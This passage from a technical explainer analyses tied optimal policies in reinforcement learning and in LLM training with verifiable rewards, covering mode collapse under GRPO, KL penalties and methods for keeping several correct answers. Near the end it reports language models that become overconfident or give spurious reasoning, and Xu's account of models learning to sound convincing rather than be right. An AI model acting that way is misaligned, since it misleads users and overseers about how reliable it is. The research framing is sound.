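Entropy regularisation restores continuity. Xu proves that if the rewards change by at most $\delta$, the share of probability that moves in any state is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\tau(1-\gamma)}.$$

For $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward change of 0.001 moves at most 5% of the probability. A bonus of 0.001 for going south has a much smaller effect, raising the robot's probability of going south from 50% to 50.2%. At a temperature of 0.001, the bound exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative, and the same bonus raises the probability from 50% to 73.1%. The policy is still continuous at this temperature, but it is nearly as sensitive as an unregularised one.

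A higher temperature makes the agent choose the worse action more often. At a temperature of 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, it does so 26.9% of the time.

### The agent may not have learned the optimal policy

These results describe policies that are optimal for a reward, with or without an entropy bonus, but training on that reward may produce a policy that isn't optimal. Turner, whose dissertation supplied several of the uniqueness lemmas, argues in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and needn't become the agent's goal. The essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the environment.

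The delivery robot illustrates the difference. It starts equally likely to take either corridor and learns by a basic policy-gradient rule with a learning rate of 1. If it goes north on its first delivery, its probability of going north rises to 71%. After that, the average update to its preference is zero because the corridors are equally good, so the reward does not push it back towards an even split. A strong habit of going north may therefore have begun by chance.

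In the essay, Turner also questions the use of convergence theorems, which state when a learning algorithm must reach an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it, so a large reward anywhere within reach eventually affects the policy. Turner objects that real agents don't explore everything, and that an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Training also can't separate reward from whatever always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. A robot that had learned to approach red things might prefer a corridor with a red floor, even if the reward made both corridors equal.

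Turner offers this as a model of how training works, without experiments, and admits to being unsure of it. The essay also leaves out agents that start from a pretrained language model. The argument is weakest for examples like the delivery robot, because convergence theorems apply in a small environment where the learner keeps trying every action. But ties are hard to detect even if training only sometimes stops short of the best policy, which is a much weaker claim than Turner's.

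In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal policy for driving a simulated taxi, which must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Of these, 82 behaved identically and always finished the task, while the other 18 sometimes or always failed. The failures came from imperfect learning rather than ties, since the training data gave only one correct action for each state.

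The 82 successful networks all made the same choices but differed in how much they relied on each input. Gross and colleagues measured how strongly each input affected a network's output and found that fuel was the second most important input for some networks and the third for others. This is an example of the Rashomon effect, in which several models make the same predictions while relying on different features of the data.

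The differences became visible when the task changed. Five networks that always completed five jobs were given seven, and their success rates were 100%, 94%, 18%, 0% and 0%. The experiment doesn't establish whether the rankings of inputs predict which networks fail, and it isn't direct evidence about tied rewards because the networks learned by imitation. But it does mean that agents that behave identically in one environment may respond differently to options they haven't yet encountered, so their agreement is poor evidence that they value those options alike.

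### Tests that would help

A more direct test is to estimate the action values. An experimenter can place the robot at the depot, force it to go north, let it continue as usual and record the discounted return, then do the same for south. Suppose returns vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.3. Estimating the difference between the two mean returns to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 70 runs for each corridor. Estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 6,900 runs for each, and to within 0.001 about 690,000.

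As with estimated feature totals, we can't prove an exact tie because of sampling error. If the estimated difference is 0.002, plus or minus 0.003, we can conclude only that there is a near-tie with a gap of at most 0.005. The estimates also depend on what the agent does after its first step. If it handles the south corridor badly, south will look worse than it would be for an optimal agent.

*Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) estimates $Q^*$ itself, starting with a prior over possible action values and updating it using the Bellman optimality equations for the state-action pairs the agent has tried. This gives a probability distribution for each value, which could be used to calculate the chance that an action gap is below 0.01. The method is developed for undiscounted tasks that end in a terminal state. If the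 agent has explored only part of the environment, infinitely many sets of action values usually fit the data, so the calculated chance may depend heavily on the prior.

Their agent also uses its uncertainty to explore, choosing each action with the probability that it is the best. If its estimate of south's advantage is normally distributed with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, it goes south about 66% of the time, so it too alternates between routes without a tie.

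Training many agents with different seeds can distinguish between some of the explanations. If half of them go north, half go south, and the two groups earn clearly different returns, at least one group hasn't finished learning. If their returns agree to within a small error, the routes are probably tied or nearly tied. The result is harder to interpret if all the agents take the same route, because every seed may share the same rule for breaking ties. Reversing the order of the actions in the program would expose a rule that always picks the first one. Reducing the churn would also help for value-based agents, and *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) proposes a method for doing this.

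Another test is to change the reward slightly. A bonus for going south raises that route's value by the size of the bonus. If the routes tie, any positive bonus makes the route that receives it the only optimal one. If south is ahead by 0.001, a bonus of 0.0005 for north leaves south optimal, while a bonus of 0.002 makes north optimal. Trying several bonuses therefore gives upper and lower limits for the gap, provided that the learner can detect differences that small. With an entropy-regularised agent, it is better to lower the temperature first, because an observer would need about 150,000 deliveries to notice the effect of a 0.001 bonus at a temperature of 0.1, but only about 20 at a temperature of 0.001.

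Testing for a tie requires several training runs with each version of the reward. In one experiment, Xu trained two copies of a large text-and-image model on the same data, with separate reward models for safety, human values and general tasks. Only the safety reward model differed, and only slightly, but the copies scored quite differently on a range of safety and values tests. A third copy, trained with the first copy's rewards but without about 200 ambiguous prompts, also differed considerably. These results are consistent with a jump between nearly tied policies. But Xu trained only one model per condition, and acknowledges that training noise makes repeated runs differ in ways the theory doesn't cover. Several runs with identical rewards and data would show how much of the difference comes from the random seed.

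## What happens when language models are trained on right-or-wrong rewards?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model answers a problem and a program checks the answer, giving 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. For a maths problem, the program may compare the final number with a stored solution, and for a coding problem, it may run the code against a set of tests. Developers use such rewards to train models to reason. Most problems have many acceptable answers, if only because a model can word the same solution in different ways. These answers all earn 1, so the tie between them follows from the reward itself and can be found without repeated training runs.

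### Every mixture of accepted answers is optimal

If we treat a whole answer as one action, a policy's expected reward is the total probability it gives to accepted answers:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y \text{ accepted}} \pi(y).$$

Suppose a model is asked to name a prime number between 10 and 20. A model that always writes 11 scores 1, and so does a model that chooses among 11, 13, 17 and 19 in any proportions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the objective as completely flat over this set of policies. Raising the reward for an accepted answer from 1 to 2 leaves them all tied, so the ties don't depend on the size of the reward.

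There are also ties inside each answer. If we treat each token as an action instead, an optimal continuation earns 1 from any point where an accepted answer is still possible within the length limit. Training of this kind usually applies no discount, so every token that keeps such an answer possible has $Q^* = 1$. A token that starts a mistaken argument therefore ties with one that starts a sound argument, as long as there is room to correct the mistake. (With a discount rate below 1, shorter accepted answers would be worth more.)

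### The reference model sets the ratio between correct answers

Training starts from a model that already writes fluent text, and developers often penalise the new policy for moving away from it. Call this reference model $a$. The penalised objective for a policy $q$ is

$$J_\beta(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{a(y)},$$

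where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Now define a new distribution, proportional to the reference probability times an exponential of the reward:

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting it into the objective gives $J_\beta(q) = \beta\,[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta)]$. Only the KL term depends on $q$, and it is smallest only when $q = p_\beta$. The penalised objective therefore has exactly one optimal policy, however many answers the checker accepts.

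For example, suppose the reference model gives probability 0.3 to one correct answer, 0.1 to another and 0.6 to a wrong one. With $\beta = 0.5$, we multiply the first two by $e^2$, or about 7.39, and leave the third unchanged. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
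| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The first correct answer stays three times as likely as the second in every row, because the reward multiplies both by the same factor. The 3 to 1 ratio comes from the reference model, which may have learned it just from how often certain phrases appeared in its training text.

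As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the optimum approaches 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model because it is the reference model with its wrong answers discarded. This convergence is the single-choice case of the earlier result that the policy approaches the reward-optimal policy with the smallest penalty as the temperature falls.

This assumes that the model can represent any distribution. Dymetman argues that a real model often can't represent the filtered model exactly, and that lowering $\beta$ then pushes training towards a few accepted answers. In a toy example with three correct and two wrong answers, imagine a model that can represent only two policies. The first is right 93% of the time and keeps the reference ratios among the correct answers. The second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. The second policy's divergence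 from the reference model is larger by about 0.78, so it is optimal once $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because its extra 0.05 of reward then outweighs the extra penalty.

Other training methods can change the ratio even at their optimum. In self-distillation, a model is given a correct answer to the problem as a demonstration, scores a fresh attempt with that answer in its context, and is then trained to match those probabilities without it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) shows that this multiplies the ratio between two correct answers by a factor that depends on how much the demonstrations favour each. If the demonstrations double the relative odds of the first answer, the 3 to 1 ratio becomes 6 to 1. A penalty with $\beta = 1$ limits it to about 4.2 to 1. Common answers are more likely to be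 used as demonstrations, so the factor tends to favour the answer that was already more common.

### Without the penalty, sampling favours the leader

Some developers drop the penalty because they find it too restrictive for long chains of reasoning. The objective then scores all correct answers equally, and the learning algorithm determines which of them the model keeps producing.

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to the same problem and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Both correct answers have the same advantage, but an answer sampled three times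 contributes three updates.

We can follow one step of the simplest version, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The model gives each answer a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. On average, the update to a logit is proportional to the answer's probability times its advantage. With the reference probabilities above, the average reward is 0.4, so the updates are $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ for the first correct answer, $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$ for the second and $0.6 \times (-0.4) = -0.24$ for the wrong one. With a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become 0.38, 0.11 and 0.50. Both correct answers become more likely, but the ratio of the first to the second grows from 3 to about 3.4.

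Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the continuous version of this rule. For two correct answers with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it reduces to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_1}{p_2} = (1 - J)(p_1 - p_2),$$

where $J$ is the probability of being correct. Whichever answer is ahead pulls further ahead. Only exact equality would last, and random sampling destroys it, since eight samples can't even divide equally among three answers.

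Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, using a setting small enough that they could observe the probability of every output. Their model chose among 20 outputs, three of which were correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using five random seeds for each of three starting points.

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Which output came to dominate | Final entropy among correct outputs |
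|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The first, in all five runs | About 16% of the maximum |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The first, in all five runs | About 32% of the maximum |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | The first in three runs, each of the others in one | – |

Entropy is highest when the three outputs are equally likely. A value of 16% corresponds, for example, to one output with 96% of the probability and about 2% for each of the others. The probability of giving some correct output stayed high throughout. In the last row, neither the reward nor the starting model favoured any of the three outputs, so chance determined which one ended up most likely.

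Once a correct answer becomes rare, it is hard to recover. With eight samples per problem, an answer with probability 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of groups, and in this small setting training doesn't directly raise the probability of an answer that doesn't appear. Lochab and colleagues therefore call the collapse irreversible. Whether this holds in a neural network is less clear, because training on one answer also changes the probabilities of related ones.

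Sinha and colleagues' equation doesn't support their stronger claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy or regularisation. A KL penalty changes the objective to one whose optimum gives positive probability to every answer the reference model can produce. Even without a penalty, the factor $1 - J$ shrinks as the model improves, so when rewards are equal the ratio grows more and more slowly. In the three-answer example it eventually grows like the square root of training time. GRPO slows this growth further, because a group of eight correct answers has no differences in reward and produces no update.

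The experiments on penalties don't all agree. Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a test with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions. GRPO kept both regions at every positive penalty they tried, while self-distillation collapsed onto one at every penalty. Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO with an entropy bonus still collapsed on a grid with two equally rewarded outcomes, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. The trained agent almost always reached the first outcome, compared with 83% of the time for an agent choosing paths at random.

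*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes a stronger proposition, that without an entropy bonus every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single answer. The prime-number example contradicts this, since an even mixture of 11 and 13 is also optimal. The short proof relies on the fact that a linear objective reaches its maximum at some corner of the set of policies, which shows that a single-answer optimum exists but doesn't rule out others. Collapse onto one answer therefore comes from the training process, since a model that never collapses can earn just as much reward.

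### Measuring the loss of correct solutions

Researchers usually look for this collapse by comparing two scores. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@64 is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 samples is correct. Several earlier studies that Dymetman cites found that training on right-or-wrong rewards raises pass@1 but lowers the score for large numbers of samples, sometimes below what the model scored before this training.

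A tie among perfect policies can't explain a lower pass@64 on the training problems, because a model that is always correct on a problem has a pass@64 of 100% there, however narrow its answers are. Narrowness lowers pass@64 on problems the model hasn't mastered. Suppose two methods work equally well in training, but half of the new problems can be solved only with the first method and half only with the second. A model that always uses the first method has a pass@1 and a pass@64 of 50%. A model that picks one of the two at random on each attempt also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@64 is almost 100%.

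Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a task with this structure. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to find a path through a graph from a start node to one of two target nodes. Several chains of nodes led to the targets. Each chain contained one kind of thing, such as birds or fruit, and some were shorter than others. In the hardest test, the experimenters cut the chains leading to one of the targets, leaving fewer working routes. The self-distilled models did well on ordinary graphs but solved none of the graphs in this test. They had learned to rely on the easy routes because the training reward didn't require them to learn any others.

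Counting distinct solutions directly is harder, because two answers may differ only in wording. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) first discard accepted answers whose reasoning is invalid, then group the rest by main strategy. They then compute the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy of the strategies' probabilities. If three strategies have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the effective number is 2.83. If training changes these probabilities to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the effective number falls to 1.48, so the model has retained 52% of its original breadth.

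Yu and colleagues trained models with three and seven billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using six variants of this method. The effective number of strategies fell in every trained model for which they could report it. Models that kept more strategies also tended to solve more problems when allowed many attempts. Yu and colleagues describe this link as exploratory, and they trained each model with only one random seed.

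Their results also suggest that token entropy, the randomness of individual tokens, is an unreliable substitute. One method reduced token entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its two models still solved 61% and 71% of problems in a standard maths test. Token entropy was also higher in failed answers than in successful ones. A fall in entropy may therefore mean that the model has stopped making certain mistakes, settled on one way of phrasing a solution, or lost a strategy.

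### Ways to keep several correct answers

The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, but it also rewards variety among wrong answers. In the setting with three correct outputs out of 20, a bonus with temperature 0.1 makes the three correct outputs equally likely at the optimum and leaves the other 17 a total of about 0.03%. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong outputs get 43%. The exponential formula gives every output some probability, contrary to Lochab and colleagues' statement that a small enough bonus leaves wrong outputs with none. The problem of probability going to wrong outputs is much worse for a language model, where wrong answers vastly outnumber correct ones.

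Lochab and colleagues instead add a penalty that applies only within the set of correct answers. The penalty is zero when all correct answers are equally likely, so the unique optimum gives each of them the same probability and gives wrong answers none. One argument for this target is that some correct answers might stop working after training. If one of three fails, a model that spreads its answers evenly is still right two times in three, while a model that has collapsed to a single answer is always wrong if that answer is the one that fails.

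The method gives rare correct answers a larger share of each update. Suppose a group contains three copies of one correct answer, which has probability 0.3, and one copy of another, which has probability 0.1. GRPO gives the copies equal weight, so the common answer gets 75% of the total. With the penalty at 0.2, the strength used in the experiments, the common answer gets 70% and the rare one gets 30%. Lochab and colleagues tested the method by training three models on 10,000 maths problems and averaging their scores over five test sets.

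| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, with penalty | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

The penalty raised pass@64 by three to five points on average, but the smallest model lost two points of pass@1. The largest gain on any single test was four problems out of 30, which took Qwen2.5-7B from 43% to 57% on the AIME 2024 competition. On the second model, an existing method that adds an entropy term to the advantage nearly matched the penalty, with an average pass@64 of 83.1%.

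Sinha and colleagues divide the reward for an outcome by the outcome's current probability, which cancels the advantage that common outcomes have. In the three-answer example, the logit updates become 0.4 for the first correct answer, 0.8 for the second and −1.2 for the wrong one, so the rarer correct answer now catches up. Training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so equally correct answers end up equally likely. The method works only because the algorithm treats the probability in the denominator as a fixed number. If it didn't, the expected scaled reward would be $\sum_y p(y) \times r(y)/p(y)$, which is the same for every policy that gives each outcome a nonzero probability.

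They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning tasks in which every valid answer is known, and measured the share of valid answers that the trained model produced. The share rose from 16% with GRPO to 44% with the method on a causal reasoning task, from 32% to 90% on 3D shape reconstruction, and from 10% to 61% on a Boolean logic task. Some of GRPO's low scores may reflect a starting model that already favored a few answers, since these runs included a KL penalty, which preserves the starting model's relative probabilities among valid answers.

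The method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group, so it is sensitive to group size. With groups of four, it found only 18% of the valid answers on the causal task. It also needs a definition of an outcome. If the outcome is defined as the final number in a maths problem with one correct answer, all correct solutions get the same scaling and the method does nothing to preserve different lines of reasoning.

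In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) have the designer specify several rewards, each with a probability, instead of one reward that accepts every correct answer. The model produces a set of answers, and its score under each reward is the score of the best answer in the set.

Suppose one reward accepts only answer A, another accepts only answer B, and both are equally likely. A model that draws two answers and chooses A with probability $p$ each time has an expected score of

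$$\tfrac12\big[1-(1-p)^2\big] + \tfrac12\big[1-p^2\big].$$

The score is 0.5 if the model always gives the same answer, and reaches its maximum of 0.75 only when $p$ is one half. The earlier guarantee that a deterministic policy is always among the best doesn't apply, because the score depends on two answers together. If the first reward has probability 0.75, the optimal $p$ is 0.75 with two draws but about 0.59 with four. The designer can therefore choose the proportions, though they depend on both the number of draws and the rewards' probabilities.

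In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues used four rewards for correct maths answers of different lengths. Ordinary training mostly produced answers between 400 and 1,600 characters long. The new objective produced answers of all four lengths with the same overall accuracy.

The table compares what each objective implies for two correct answers whose reference probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1.

| Objective | Optimal split between the correct answers | What determines the split |
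|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward alone | Any | Nothing in the objective |
| With a KL penalty | 75% and 25% | The reference model |
| With Lochab and colleagues' penalty | 50% and 50% | A rule of equal shares |
| With Sinha and colleagues' scaling | 50% and 50% | The size of each reward |
| GX-Chen and colleagues' objective, two draws | 50% and 50% for equally likely rewards | The designer's probabilities |

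### When does the tie show that something is missing?

A tie matters if the tied policies differ in something the designer cares about. GX-Chen and colleagues mention a user who asks for Python code to reverse a list. Several versions would work and earn the same reward, but the reward leaves out nothing that matters to a user who needs only one, even if the model always writes the same version.

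The problem is different for a chemist who asks for 100 candidate molecules, because 100 copies of one good molecule score as well as 100 different ones. The reward has to distinguish between whole sets of answers, and adding a term to the reward for a single answer cannot do that, just as it could not in the rock, paper, scissors example. The remedies above therefore change the objective, by penalising an uneven distribution or by scoring several answers together.

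The reasoning behind an answer can also matter. A student could simplify 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and get 1/4, which is correct even though the method is invalid. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives this the same reward as a valid simplification. Yu and colleagues distinguish between the correctness of an answer and the validity of its reasoning, since an accepted answer doesn't show that the steps before it were valid. The reward is therefore underspecified for someone building a maths tutor, though it is complete for someone who needs only the number.

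A reward that checks only the answer also leaves out honesty about uncertainty. If a model states its confidence after its answer, it gets the same reward for "certain" as for "probably wrong", even though the designer cares about the difference. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024 problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of how far its confidence exceeded its accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Equal rewards alone don't explain why confidence went up rather than down, so the cause must be the training process or the starting model.

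Adding the missing calibration term to the reward can reduce accuracy. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, two earlier methods that mixed correctness and calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) improved calibration but lost accuracy. Their own method had the model state its confidence separately and rewarded those tokens separately. Across five maths tests, the average calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, while accuracy matched GRPO's. If the confidence statement comes after the answer and gets its own reward, the designer can break the tie between confidence levels without changing which answers score best.

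### Xu's account of incomplete rewards

Xu, whose continuity results describe how optimal policies jump at a tie, also uses ties to explain several known failures of language models. Xu argues that a training reward often covers only part of what the designer wants, so many policies are optimal for that part and some of them neglect the rest. *The Policy Cliff* suggests that a model may therefore be acting optimally for an incomplete reward when it gives spurious reasoning for correct answers, disobeys instructions while solving problems, or learns to sound convincing rather than to be right.

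The proposed remedy is a small bonus that breaks the tie. Suppose two answers are correct but only one follows the requested format. A bonus of 0.01 for the format makes that answer the only optimal one, while a well-formatted wrong answer still earns less than a correct one.

With a KL penalty, a bonus of 0.01 may have little effect. Suppose the reference model prefers the badly formatted answer by 3 to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the bonus multiplies the odds of the well-formatted answer by $e^{0.02}$, so the ratio falls only to 2.94 to 1. Making the two answers equally likely would take a bonus of about 0.55. At $\beta = 0.001$, a bonus of 0.01 would be enough to make the model almost always choose the well-formatted answer. The bonus also has to outweigh any loss of accuracy. If the model is right 92% of the time when it ignores the format and 90% of the time when it follows it, ignoring the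 format earns more reward unless the bonus exceeds 0.02.

Xu attributes these failures to ties, but this is an interpretation and doesn't follow from the continuity theorems. Other explanations fit some of the failures at least as well. If human raters give higher scores to persuasive wrong answers, a model can learn to persuade because the reward favours persuasion, without any tie. The size of the honesty bonus needed to correct a failure would help distinguish the two explanations. With a weak enough penalty, a tiny bonus should correct a failure caused by a tie, but it wouldn't overcome a reward that favours persuasion.

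### Reward models that agree in testing

For tasks without an automatic checker, such as writing a summary, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores as the reward. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same data could perform about equally well on answers similar to their training data, yet give very different scores to answers from a language model trained to maximise the score from one of them. Optimising for one reward model then failed to raise the score from another.

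They called such reward models underspecified, meaning that the training data don't determine the reward. This is the observer's problem from inverse reinforcement learning rather than an omission by the designer. It can occur even without ties, because each reward model may give a single answer the highest score, but that answer may differ from one model to another.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models helped, especially when the models came from separate pretraining runs, but didn't solve the problem, because all the models in a group sometimes made the same mistake.

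GX-Chen and colleagues applied their uncertain rewards to this problem by training a small language model, Gemma 2B, on maths questions with eight simulated judges. Each judge rewarded only answers that matched its own target. Depending on the noise level, six, three or one of the eight judges had the correct target, and the training setup did not identify which. Scoring sets of answers against each judge separately gave better results than ordinary training at all three noise levels. It also gave better results than two cautious ways of combining the judges, which used either the lowest of the eight scores or the average minus a standard deviation.

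The lowest score is a weak alternative here because whenever the judges have different targets, no answer satisfies all eight, and every answer ties at zero. Averaging can also produce a tie. If all eight judges had different targets, each target would earn an average of 1/8, and ordinary training would not favor any of them. The new objective would instead have a single optimum that gives each target a probability of 1/8, so a user who drew many answers would probably find the correct one among them, provided at least one judge had the right target. If all eight shared the same wrong target, the only optimal answer would be wrong.
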